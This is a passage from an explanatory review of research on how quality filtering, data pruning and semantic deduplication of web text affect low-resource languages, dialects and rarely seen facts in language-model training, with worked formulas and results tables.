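The researchers describe the threshold that removed almost 65 percent of the Swahili text as the best, although the model trained after 70 percent removal scored slightly higher. That difference means little because there was only one model per threshold, and scores also changed by a point between 5 and 10 percent removal. The improvement from about 9 to about 11 is more convincing because the three strictest thresholds all produced it.

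The likely explanation is that much of the low-confidence text was not Swahili, or was barely text at all, though native speakers did not check it. In Hindi, the model trained on half the text did worse than the one trained on all of it, presumably because filtering had begun to remove good Hindi.

Testing every threshold in more than a thousand languages would be too expensive, so the researchers used a formula. It sets each language's threshold one standard deviation below the median confidence score, with a minimum of 0.3 and a maximum of 0.9. The formula gives 0.3 for Swahili, which is within the range that worked best. For Hindi it gives 0.68, which removes 20 to 25 percent of the text, while the best Hindi scores came from removing 10 percent or less. An automatic threshold can evidently remove too much text, though here the loss was at most about half a point.

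These results complicate the claim that pruning removes rare text disproportionately. A language can lose most of the documents labeled as that language and still keep nearly all of its genuine text, if the deleted documents were mostly mislabeled. Measuring the harm requires knowing how many of the deleted documents were really in the language, and nobody has checked this for most small languages.

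### Rules that developers wrote for English

Many quality rules began as descriptions of normal English. One widely used set, which DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model, discards a page unless it contains at least two of eight stop words, which are common words such as "the", "of" and "with". This rule removes menus and gibberish in English, but it would discard nearly every page in Swahili.

Penedo and colleagues therefore made a separate stop-word list for each language from the most frequent words in its Wikipedia edition. The list for Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana with about a million speakers, failed badly. After language identification and stop-word filtering, the "Dagbani" data came to two terabytes, most of it English and German, while the finished collection in all languages is only 20 terabytes. Editors of Dagbani Wikipedia had copied English articles to translate later,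 so the stop-word list contained English words. The researchers removed English text from the small Wikipedias and rebuilt the lists. With its new list, the Dagbani filter removed more than 99 percent of the data.

Filters with English settings for word length and punctuation also wrongly discard text in other languages. A word-length limit meant to catch strings of computer code can also remove ordinary prose in a language with long words. Thai writers seldom end a sentence with a full stop, so a punctuation cut-off suited to English would reject good Thai pages.

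The researchers compared several ways of adapting the cut-offs:

- Keep the English value.
- Place the cut-off as many standard deviations from the language's average as the English cut-off is from the English average.
- Choose the value that removes the same share of text as the English rule removes in English.
- Choose the value that removes exactly 10 percent of a reference text, such as the language's Wikipedia.
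- Scale the English value by the ratio of the two languages' medians.

They trained 207 models to compare these methods in nine languages. For two of the three groups of rules, they trained no models with the English values, because they had excluded any combination in which a single rule would delete more than 75 percent of the text in at least one language, or would delete nothing. For the remaining group, which detects repetition, the English values worked better than no filtering, and the standard-deviation method worked better still. The 10 percent method worked best for the rules on line endings, and matching the English removal share worked best for those on word length.

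Adapted rules still discard a lot of text. When applied separately, the chosen versions of the three groups of rules removed an average of 40, 47 and 26 percent of the web text across nine languages. These averages don't show whether Swahili lost more than French.

Some limits stayed the same in every language, including a minimum of 50 words per document. This rule would discard a 45-word notice in Nahuatl, even though Nahuatl packs so much into each word that the notice could hold as much information as a 225-word article in another language. For languages without a Wikipedia, the researchers used GlotLID's training text as the reference, which in many small languages is largely the Bible. A chat thread with short lines and little punctuation looks very unusual compared with scripture, whether or not it is good text.

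### Whose writing gets high scores

A learned filter's choices depend heavily on the examples of good text that the developer trains it on. Most research on whose writing these filters reject concerns English, and the two earliest studies here examine filters that are now several years old.

OpenAI trained the quality filter for GPT-3 (2020) to separate Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random Common Crawl pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter from its published description and applied it to 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. The articles are all one genre, and the researchers could match each school's location to census data.

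In an analysis of 968 schools, articles scored higher on average if they came from larger schools or from urban areas with more graduates and more expensive homes. The effects were modest. With the other factors held constant, articles from an entirely rural county scored about 7 points lower on a 100-point scale than articles from an entirely urban one, and a doubling of home values added 1 point. Together, the factors explained 14 percent of the variation between schools.

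An article's subject affected its score much more. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those wholly about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Writing in the first or second person lowered the score by about 5 points. The filter gave articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets much the same range of scores, so a high score did not indicate accuracy.

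In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the question from schools to the wider web. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used software to extract each owner's interests, occupation and location from that page, and ran ten filters on another page from the same site. Six were quality filters and four measured how likely a page was to be English. For most of the learned filters, they simulated removing the lowest-scoring 10 percent of pages.

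Subject also had a large effect. The Gopher rules removed 47 percent of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19 percent from sites about law. A copy of the GPT-3 filter removed a third of the pages by home inspectors, more than three times its overall rate, and gave high scores to pages by news correspondents and game developers. Contrary to expectation, nearly all the filters kept more pages by individuals than by organizations, and a country's economic output had no significant relationship with the scores of its pages.

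CLD2, an English-identification program, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Part of the difference came from subject matter, since many of the East Asian sites sold industrial equipment. But Asian pages still received the lowest scores from all four English-identification programs after Lucy and colleagues accounted for topic and length. The software mistook some English pages for another language because they were full of local names. Other pages mixed languages or repeated the same content in two. Developers usually assign one language label to a whole document, so a page that mixes a small language with English could be discarded too.

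Many of the filters behind current models are newer than the ones in those two studies. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 newer filters on African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak. They used a classifier to select web pages likely to be in this variety and an equal number in what they call White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the 16 filters scored the African American Language pages lower on average.

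The selection method weakens this result. The researchers selected pages to which the classifier assigned a probability of at least 0.8. But when native speakers checked a different web corpus, they found features of African American Language in only 31 percent of texts that scored between 0.8 and 0.9, and in 23 percent of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Quality filters should reject such lists, so some of the gap between the two groups may reflect junk rather than dialect.

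A simpler filter, a block list of offensive words, had a larger and clearer effect in the same study. C4, a widely used English corpus, exists in versions with and without the list applied. Based on the document counts that Deas and colleagues report, the list removed about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those the classifier labelled as African American Language. The labels are just as unreliable here, and many of the removed texts were song lyrics.

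None of these studies examined a low-resource language, but they make it plausible that a filter trained on encyclopedias and news would score informal writing poorly in any language. If so, the subjects and styles left in a small corpus may matter more for safety than its total size, since people usually make threats and discuss street drugs in informal language.

### Can software tell rare text from bad text?

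A developer could look for documents that differ from the rest, which avoids having to choose examples of good text. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2025) did this in *DCAD-2000* for 8.63 billion documents with labels for 2,282 languages. They argue that fixed rules can't suit so many languages, noting that average document length ranges from under 100 words in some to about 4,000 in others.

For each document they computed eight numbers: its length, how often it repeats characters and words, its shares of special characters, stop words and offensive words, its language-identification confidence, and its perplexity. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case a small one trained on the language's Wikipedia. An algorithm called Isolation Forest then looked for unusual combinations. It splits the documents at random values of these features, again and again, until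 each document is alone. An unusual document ends up alone after few splits. If *h* is a document's average number of splits and *c*(*n*) is the number expected in a sample of *n* documents, its anomaly score is

φ = 2^(−*h*/*c*(*n*))

For a sample of 256 documents, *c*(*n*) is about 10.2. A document that needs 4 splits scores 0.76, and one that needs 12 scores 0.44. The software deletes documents whose scores reach a threshold, which the researchers left at the algorithm's default.

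The method assumes that most documents are good and treats unusual ones as bad, with no separate test for bad text. A Yoruba page about an uncommon illness could survive, because ordinary prose on a rare subject has ordinary values for most of the eight features. Proverbs, song lyrics and chat are at greater risk, since they repeat words or differ from Wikipedia in style. Specialist vocabulary can also raise perplexity, but only in languages that have a Wikipedia model. In other languages, every document gets a perplexity of 500, so that feature can't distinguish good text from bad.

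Shen and colleagues published document counts before and after cleaning, which makes it possible to compare removal rates under one method.

| Label | Documents before cleaning | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.41 billion | 7% |
| Hindi | 31.6 million | 8% |
| Hausa | 6.15 million | 11% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 6.14 million | 8% |
| Zulu | 2.76 million | 11% |
| Igbo | 1.71 million | 7% |
| Linear A | 1.64 million | 17% |
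| Yoruba | 1.22 million | 9% |

Hausa and Zulu lost a somewhat larger share of their text than English, but Igbo did not, so these figures give little support to the idea that cleaning removes much more of the text in small languages. The figures don't cover all filtering, because other developers had already filtered much of this text.

The Linear A row is a useful test of the method because nobody writes web pages in this undeciphered script from Bronze Age Crete. The 1.64 million documents with that label must almost all be encoding errors, stray symbols or other mistakes. The software removed a larger share of them than of English documents, but it still kept 1.37 million. It also kept 3.9 million of the 4.59 million documents labelled as cuneiform.

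Moroccan Arabic provides a similar test with a living language. Shen and colleagues took part of their data from the collection by Penedo and colleagues, where only about 4 percent of the text labelled Moroccan Arabic was genuine, even after wordlist filtering. If the rest of their data was no better, at most about 250,000 of their 6.14 million documents were genuine. The software kept 5.67 million, so more than 95 percent of the cleaned corpus would still be mislabelled.

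The cleaning raised benchmark scores in all nine languages in which Shen and colleagues trained a model, so it evidently removes some text that hurts performance. But none of those nine corpora was as badly mislabelled as the Moroccan Arabic one appears to be. When most of a corpus is in the wrong language, the correctly labelled documents are the outliers, so a stricter threshold could delete them first.

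## Do pruning scores and semantic deduplication cut small groups hardest?

Some developers rank documents by how well a trained model can predict them, then keep only those that are easiest to predict, hardest to predict or in between. The effect on rare text depends on which group they keep.

### Why rare text ends up at the extremes

The simplest such score is perplexity, which a developer computes with an existing language model, the reference model. For a text *z* of *n* tokens, *t*₁ to *t*ₙ,

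PPL(*z*) = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log P(*t*ⱼ | *t*₁, …, *t*ⱼ₋₁))

Here P is the probability that the reference model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. A page about a rare illness, or in a language that was rare in the reference model's training data, contains many low-probability tokens, so its perplexity is usually high.

Error-based difficulty scores come from research on image classifiers. One of them, EL2N (error L2-norm), measures how far a network's predicted probabilities are from the correct answer. If a network with two classes gives the right one a probability of 0.9, it is off by 0.1 on each class, and the score is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or about 0.14. If it gives the right class only 0.2, the score is about 1.13. For text, each token in the vocabulary is a class, and a passage's score is the average over its tokens.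 Researchers usually calculate EL2N early in training, when a network has learned common patterns but few rare ones, so rare examples tend to score high.

Rare text can also have low perplexity. Many small corpora consist largely of Bible text and templated articles, which are easy to predict. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, also affects the score. If a model assigns a Yoruba word a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the word is a single token, its perplexity is 1,000. If the tokenizer splits the word into five tokens with the same overall probability, the perplexity is the fifth root of 1,000, or about 4.

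Suppose a developer ranks a multilingual corpus by perplexity and keeps 70 percent of it, and one language's documents are spread evenly over the top quarter of the ranking.

| Documents the developer keeps | Share of that language deleted |
|---|---|
| Lowest 70% | 100% |
| Middle 70% | 60% |
| Highest 70% | 0% |
| Random 70% | 30% |

Ranking each language separately would limit the loss to 30 percent in every language. But the same problem would then arise for rare subjects and dialects within each language.

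### Which part of the ranking improves a model

Developers of earlier perplexity filters mostly removed the highest-scoring text, assuming it was unnatural. In *When Less is More*, Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the alternatives on 7.6 billion tokens from a 2022 Common Crawl snapshot. They kept 10, 30, 50 or 70 percent of the data, from the bottom, middle or top of the perplexity ranking, and trained a new model on each selection. Most of these models had 124 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

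Training on text from the middle of the ranking worked best, and training on the easiest text worked worst. With a 52-billion-parameter reference model, training on the middle half improved perplexity on unseen text by 0.97 percent over training on everything, and training on the middle 30 percent improved it by 0.80 percent. EL2N performed about as well as random deletion, although it takes far more computation.

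These averages could easily hide a loss of rare text. If small languages made up 0.1 percent of the test tokens, and pruning made each of those tokens 2.7 times less probable, overall perplexity would rise by only 0.1 percent. Marion and colleagues also found that a reference model trained on Wikipedia ranked documents better than one trained on Common Crawl. Their Wikipedia data was entirely in English, so a Swahili page would probably have a very high perplexity under that model.

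*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason why the best pruning rule may differ between languages. The paper analyzes a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, and treats examples close to the boundary as hard. When data was plentiful, keeping the hardest examples worked best, because the classifier could learn the easy ones anyway. When data was scarce, keeping the hardest examples did worse than random deletion, and keeping the easiest worked better. The same switch appeared in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. If it also occurs in text, a rule that improves an English model could weaken a Yoruba one, even if the developer ranks each language's examples separately.

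### What happens to weak classes in image data

It is easier to see which groups pruning harms in image datasets, because every picture has a class label and researchers can measure accuracy for each class. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten pruning scores on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. All the scores amplified differences in class size, which hurt accuracy, so the researchers forced the selections to be more balanced in all their ImageNet experiments. They found no substantial differences in pruning's effects across classes in a preliminary check, but they probably ran that check with the balancing in place.

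Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024), in *DRoP*, studied the problem more systematically on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. One pruning score, dynamic uncertainty, measures how much the network's probability for the correct class varies during training, and pruning with it keeps the examples that vary most. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, this gave arguably the best average accuracy with certain networks, but very poor accuracy in the worst class. Pruning CIFAR-100 to 10 percent of its size this way removed entire classes. The method cut most from classes that were already difficult for the network, perhaps because an image that the network never learns keeps a steadily low probability and so gets a low score.

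Other scores did less damage. EL2N left relatively small differences between classes, and several methods slightly improved on the full dataset. Vysogorets and colleagues also cite an earlier EL2N study by Pote and colleagues, in which weak classes became more accurate when 80 to 90 percent of the data remained. Pruning can therefore help small groups up to a point, probably because light pruning mostly removes redundant examples of easy classes, which gives difficult classes a larger share of training.

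Random deletion is a strong baseline, especially when little data remains. Ayed and Hayou (2023) argue in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* that score-based methods are generally unsuitable for keeping 30 percent of the data or less.

The remedy that Vysogorets and colleagues propose combines random deletion with a quota for each class. They first train a network on all the data and measure its accuracy *r*ₖ on each class *k*. To keep a fraction *d* of the whole dataset, they then keep this fraction of class *k*:

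*d*ₖ = *d*(1 − *r*ₖ)/*Z*

*Z* is the network's average error rate, weighted by class size. Suppose there are two classes of equal size, the network is 90 percent accurate on one and 60 percent on the other, and a developer wants to keep half the data. *Z* is then 0.25, so the developer keeps 20 percent of the easy class and 80 percent of the hard one, choosing at random within each. If the formula gives more than 100 percent for a class, the developer keeps all of it and shares the excess among the others.

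With half of CIFAR-100 removed in this way, accuracy in the worst class rose from 35.8 to 45.4 percent, and average accuracy fell by less than 6 points. Quotas also narrowed the gaps in Waterbirds, a dataset in which a few birds appear against unusual backgrounds, such as a waterbird in a forest.

A simplified example shows why quotas can work better than careful selection. Two equally common classes differ in one measurement, with averages of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 1. A classifier assigns each example to a class by comparing its measurement with a single cut-off. The cut-off with the fewest total errors misclassifies 4.8 percent of the narrow class and 12.1 percent of the wide one. Training on twice as many examples of the wide class moves the cut-off so that both error rates are 9.1 percent. Deleting the most typical examples of each class also removes more from the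 narrow class, but it hardly moves the cut-off because the deleted examples were far from it.

### A test on hate speech

In *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*, Du, Song and colleagues (2025) pruned a hate-speech text dataset in which only 10 percent of the items were hateful. They then used the remaining data to fine-tune language models, or train existing models further for a particular task. One pruning method, LESS, selects training examples that would change the model in much the same way as a set of validation examples. It selected very few hateful items until the researchers kept 90 percent of the data, and it performed well only when they forced it to preserve the original ratio of hateful to harmless items.

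A method that selects the examples a model finds hardest to learn favored hateful items instead. Forcing this method to keep the original proportion of hateful items could make it worse. Methods with the same stated aim can also treat rare examples differently. When two methods designed to select difficult examples each chose 30 percent of the data, their selections overlapped about as much as two random ones would.

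This result is more relevant to the safety question than any of the image experiments, because the rare examples are the ones a model needs to recognize hateful text. But the data was labeled and in English, and the pruning took place after pretraining, so the result doesn't show how often web-scale pruning removes threats or slurs in Swahili.

### Deleting items that mean the same thing

MinHash misses duplicates that share a meaning but few words. Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, proposed a method to find them:

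1. An embedding model converts each document or image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its content.
2. A clustering program groups similar embeddings.
3. Within each cluster, the software measures the cosine similarity of every pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.
4. If the similarity is at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small number chosen by the developer, the items count as duplicates. The software keeps the one farthest from the cluster's center.

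Clustering makes the method practical. Comparing every pair in a collection of 400 million images would take about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ calculations, and dividing the images into 50,000 equal clusters would reduce that number 50,000-fold. The choice of which duplicate to keep hardly affects average performance, even when it is random.

Developers also use the method on text. NVIDIA includes it in its data-processing software, and *CuraWeb* (2026), which describes a pipeline for web text, applies semantic deduplication after word-based matching. Some of its clusters contained hundreds of thousands of documents, and up to 99.96 percent of a cluster was duplicate text. *CuraWeb* argues that such repetition leaves less room for rare technical knowledge, so deleting it could help preserve that knowledge. But it criticizes fixed similarity thresholds, such as 0.95, for removing too much text near the cutoff,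 and replaces them with a weighted vote.

Semantic deduplication could remove much more text from a small language if the embedding model handles that language badly. A model trained on little Yoruba might give most Yoruba pages similar embeddings because it detects the language but not the content. The software would then delete unrelated pages as duplicates. A developer could check for this risk by measuring the similarity of randomly chosen Yoruba pages before setting a threshold.

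Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) measured how semantic deduplication affects groups of people in images in *FairDeDup*. They trained one model on all 375 million image-caption pairs still available from LAION-400M, and another after SemDeDup had removed half of them. Average performance barely changed. On ImageNet, for example, the correct label was among the top five guesses 89.9 percent of the time without deduplication and 89.7 percent with it.

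The researchers then had each model classify photographs of people into 52 categories, such as occupations. For each category, they compared how often the model correctly recognized members of two groups. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, including those for FairDeDup, their modified version of the method.

| Gap between groups | Full data | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine and feminine, average | 10.4 | 11.3 | 10.9 |
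| Masculine and feminine, largest | 30.3 | 34.6 | 29.8 |
| Lighter and darker skin, average | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 |
| Lighter and darker skin, largest | 35.4 | 34.2 | 32.0 |
| Middle-aged and younger, average | 6.3 | 5.9 | 7.5 |
| Middle-aged and older, average | 9.8 | 9.6 | 8.7 |

SemDeDup widened the gender gaps, slightly narrowed the age gaps and had mixed effects on the skin-tone gaps. Each version of the data had only one model, so differences of about a point may be due to chance. The gender result is more convincing because gender imbalance also increased in a separate test of image search.

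Slyman and colleagues also deduplicated a set of photographs labelled by gender, skin tone and age to see which were deleted. Averaged over ten runs, the share of people outside the largest gender group fell from 32.9 to 31.9 percent, and the corresponding shares for skin tone and age fell by similar amounts. These drops were small compared with the loss of whole classes from CIFAR-100.

FairDeDup changes which duplicate is kept. The developer lists groups that should stay represented in the data, and the software tracks how well the images already kept from a cluster represent each group. From the next set of duplicates, it keeps the image that most resembles the least represented group. This reduced most of the gaps, though not the one between middle-aged and younger people. The software still keeps only one item from each set, so if an embedding model mistook unrelated Yoruba pages for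 duplicates, it would discard all but one of them.

### Does a translation count as a duplicate?

Multilingual embedding models often give a sentence and its translation similar embeddings. If an English page and its Yoruba translation are similar enough to pass the threshold, semantic deduplication will delete one of them. If a page has versions in 20 languages and one is kept at random, each version has a 1 in 20 chance of being kept. Losing the English version would matter little, but the Yoruba version might be the only text on the subject in that language. A developer can avoid this by deduplicating each language separately, as Penedo and colleagues did with MinHash, or by always keeping the version in the smallest language.

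Whether deleting the translation does harm depends on what it would have taught the model. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) examined this using gradients, the adjustments each text would make to a model's weights during training. They machine-translated 1,000 English web documents into Chinese, French and German, and measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of each original and its translation. They compared these values with those for pairs of unrelated English documents.

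In weaker models, a translation's gradient was often no closer to the original's than an unrelated English page's was, because the gradients mostly reflected the language and other surface features. In more capable models, the translation's gradient was consistently closer. A translation therefore acts more like a repeated document as models improve.

Kazdan and colleagues describe the loss of new information with an effective sample size. If a model trains on *n* documents that express *K* equally common meanings,

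*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)/*K*)

where *ρ* is the share of the variation between gradients that comes from meaning, as opposed to wording or language. Ten million documents with one million meanings are worth about 5 million independent documents if *ρ* is 0.1, but only about 1.7 million if *ρ* is 0.5.

The formula suggests that a very capable model loses less when a developer deletes translations. But the researchers tested only three languages, all with plentiful text. For a language that the model has barely learned, *ρ* is presumably lower, and the model would still learn much of what it would from an unrelated page by training on a translation. A Yoruba translation would also teach Yoruba words and grammar, which the English page can't. So an embedding model might mark the translation as a duplicate even though the language model could still learn from it.

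The evidence that such duplicates harm training is also indirect. Kazdan and colleagues couldn't afford to train models large enough to recognize translations well, so they tested exact repeats in models with 34 million to 344 million parameters. Repetition did more damage in larger models, but the researchers describe exact repeats as a worst case.

### From image classes to languages

The image experiments apply best to a developer who ranks all languages in one pool, as in the example with the top quarter of the ranking. Even then, languages differ in size far more than the classes in these datasets. Vysogorets and colleagues tested quotas on versions of TinyImageNet in which the largest class was up to 20 times the size of the smallest, while English has about 48,000 times as many pages as Yoruba in the crawl described earlier. Random deletion keeps the classes of a balanced image dataset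 roughly equal, but it would preserve the imbalance between languages.

An image classifier can't learn to name a class if pruning removes every picture of it, but a language model that loses the Yoruba text about a fact may still learn the fact from English and state it in Yoruba. Quotas based on error rates would also be harder to set for languages than for image classes, because tokenizers make perplexity difficult to compare between languages.

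Many multilingual pipelines separate languages before scoring text, which protects each language from complete removal. The image results then apply to subjects, dialects and styles within a language. Web pages rarely have labels for these, so a developer can't easily set quotas for Swahili slang or notice that pruning has removed most of it.

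## How often must a rare fact be seen before a model knows it?

How much a deletion affects what a model learns depends on how recall, the share of facts the model can reproduce when prompted, rises with exposures. If the model can learn a fact from one page, a filter can delete two out of three pages stating it without preventing the model from learning it. If the model needs dozens of exposures, the same filter can keep it from learning the fact even when several pages stating it remain in the training data.

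### Counting the documents behind a trivia question

The best-known measurement comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), which tested models that are now well out of date. For each trivia question, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the relevant documents in the models' training data. For a question about the poet Dante's birthplace, they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. They did this by running entity-linking software, which matches names in a text to database entries, on 2.1 terabytes of mostly English text.

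The largest model tested, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around ten relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000. People who answered a similar set of questions with the relevant Wikipedia pages in front of them did best on the rarest ones, so the rare questions weren't simply harder.

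Document counts are only a rough measure of exposures. When the researchers read one counted document for each of 300 questions, 33 percent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 percent contained something relevant. Ten counted documents might therefore provide only three real exposures. The counts can also miss documents that refer to someone or something indirectly. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) used software to label mentions throughout English Wikipedia, including phrases such as "the team", and found that models learned facts better when the text named the people or things involved. An indirect mention may therefore be worth less than a full exposure.

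To test whether the documents caused the correct answers, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4. They then chose 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every relevant document, and trained a second model on the remaining text, about 70 percent of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, but the two models differed little on questions that had few. The experiment is good evidence that removing text removes knowledge of common facts, but it is not a good test for rare facts, because the first model had learned too few of them for their deletion to matter much.

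Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to learn rare facts. Among questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of model size. Extending the line to human accuracy gave more than 10¹⁸ parameters, over five million times BLOOM's size. (The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵.)

More recent evidence suggests that the relation is not a straight line. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, checked whether 38 models could recall real scholarly references, using more than 8,900 references in all. Recall followed an S-shaped curve:

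recall = σ(*a* log *N* + *b* log *f* + *c*)

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *f* is how often the topic appears in training data, σ is the S-shaped function, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. The curve is shallow at first, then steep, then shallow again. If BLOOM's results on rare facts came from the lower bend, extending a straight line through them would overstate the model size needed. The formula also implies that a larger model needs fewer exposures to reach the same recall. Size and frequency explained 60 percent of the variation among 16 models from four families, and 74 to 94 percent within single families, so how a developer trains a model evidently matters too.

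### Controlling the number of exposures

Researchers can count exposures exactly if they invent the facts. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) made up 20,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They mixed short biographies into English web text, for a total of a billion tokens. Some people appeared once, others twice, four times and so on up to 256 times. After training a model on this text, they prompted it with the start of a sentence from a biography and checked whether it supplied the right detail.

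The model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Its recall rose from about 20 percent at roughly 10 exposures to about 80 percent at roughly 100. That range may differ for other models. The model trained on web text had only 42.5 million parameters, and larger models probably need fewer exposures. But the test was lenient, because the prompts reused wording from the training text. It also covered only one kind of fact.

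Lu and Zhang mainly studied training with 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which saves computation. On web text, the 4-bit model needed 1.52 times as many exposures to reach the same recall as the 16-bit model. At that ratio, 60 exposures in 4-bit training would produce about the same recall as 40 in 16-bit training. Yet the two models' average prediction error, which developers usually use to judge such savings, differed by only 2 percent.

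A separate experiment used a training stream made up entirely of biographies. For facts that appeared one to four times, the 4-bit model assigned the correct answer roughly half the probability that the 16-bit model did. For facts that appeared 32 times or more, the difference was small. Half of the answers in the stream were about people who appeared 256 times, and both models had learned those, so an average over all answers can hide the damage to rare facts. Average perplexity can hide the same damage when it is used to test pruning.

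### Equal cuts and unequal losses

Suppose a filter deletes two thirds of the text that states each fact, and the developer trains for the same number of passes over the remaining data. One fact falls from 60 exposures to 20, and another from 6,000 to 2,000. A simple curve that fits Lu and Zhang's approximate range can illustrate the difference:

*R*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + (31.6/*x*)^1.2)

The curve gives 20 percent recall at 10 exposures, 50 percent at about 32 and 80 percent at 100. The last rows of the table extend the curve far beyond the 256 exposures that Lu and Zhang tested, so they show only that it has flattened.

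| Exposures before | Exposures after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 12% | 4% |
| 60 | 20 | 68% | 37% |
| 600 | 200 | 97% | 90% |
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 99.8% | 99.3% |

The filter removes the same proportion of text in every row, but recall falls by 31 points for the fact with 60 exposures and by half a point for the one with 6,000. The fact with six exposures loses only 8 points, because the model probably didn't know it even without the filter. Kandpal and colleagues' deletion experiment had a similar result for rare questions.

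If pruning removes the same share of every fact's mentions, the most vulnerable facts are those that appeared barely often enough for the model to learn them. In English, many of these might be specialist facts, but in a low-resource language they might include facts that an English-speaking reader would consider common knowledge.

### Gaps between exposures and differences in wording

Models forget, so what they know depends on more than the number of exposures. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued training a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo, and inserted passages about fictional people and events. In the main tests, each passage appeared ten times, 100 training steps apart. Each exposure immediately made the correct words more probable, but the gain then faded. The share of the gain that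 remained fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Chang and colleagues infer from this pattern that a model never learns a fact, however long training lasts, if the gap between exposures is long enough for each gain to disappear. They estimated this "learnability threshold" by extending the fitted lines and caution that it probably varies between kinds of facts. If the threshold exists, a cut from 60 exposures to 20 does harm partly by tripling the average gap between them. It would also limit how far Lu and Zhang's range applies to large models, since 60 exposures spread over trillions of tokens are much farther apart than 60 spread over a billion.

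Exposures also differ in value. In the same experiments, identical copies raised the probability of the correct words more than paraphrases did, but the model forgot them faster, and the two ended at a similar level. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a clearer advantage for variety. Models trained on one repeated statement often gave roughly correct answers but scored 26 to 28 points lower under strict marking. Training on varied examples gave better strict scores on questions that required the models to apply a fact or combine it with another. Deleting an exact copy therefore probably loses less knowledge than deleting a page that words the fact differently. MinHash mostly removes exact copies, while a quality filter can remove either.

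Kandpal and colleagues suggested that more passes over less data might help models memorize facts. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) found little support for this when they updated existing chat models. They trained three models on roughly 9,000 current Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places. The models learned facts about frequently mentioned subjects but later forgot many of them. They learned little or nothing about rarely mentioned subjects. In a longer run on just the 100 main pages, recall peaked after three to five passes and collapsed well before the hundredth. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights, so pretraining from scratch may give different results. Still, a developer can't assume that repetition after pretraining will restore what pruning removed.

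### Why a single example can be worth memorizing

A theoretical argument by Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a reason to keep even text that appears only once. Feldman considered classifiers, which assign labels to examples, and defined how far a learner memorizes example *i* as

mem(*i*) = P(correct label for *i*, trained with *i*) − P(correct label for *i*, trained without *i*)

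If a model labels a photograph correctly 95 percent of the time after training on it, but only 10 percent of the time otherwise, the value is 0.85.

The argument starts from the idea that each class is a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species photographed from many angles. In a dataset of *n* examples, some subpopulations appear exactly once. If one of these makes up about 1/*n* of all data, a learner that memorizes its single example will probably get the rest of the subpopulation right too, which lowers the overall error by about 1/*n*. If it is so rare that it will hardly ever occur again, memorizing its example gains almost nothing. The learner can't tell from one example which case it is facing. In long-tailed data, subpopulations with frequencies near 1/*n* together account for a substantial share of the data, so the best strategy is to memorize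 all the single examples, including the useless ones.

Feldman's main result puts a price on failing to do so:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the learner gets wrong)

The factor τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once. Feldman calculated it for 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subpopulations that follow the 1/*r* law described earlier for web text. About 17 percent of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that the learner gets wrong adds at least 0.47/*n* to its error rate. With ten classes, the lowest possible error rate is around 15 percent, and a learner that fitted none of these examples would be about 7 points above it.

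This result depends on several assumptions:

- The learner cannot work out a rare example's label from the rest of the data.
- It does not know in advance how common each subpopulation is.
- Getting one example right helps with others from the same subpopulation.
- The observed label is more likely to be correct than any other.

Web text often violates the last of these. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cites image and language experiments that support the theory, but warns that memorizing errors can harm a model when errors are common. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) claims to be the first direct test of the theory on language tasks. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can also combine memorized rare examples to handle new cases.

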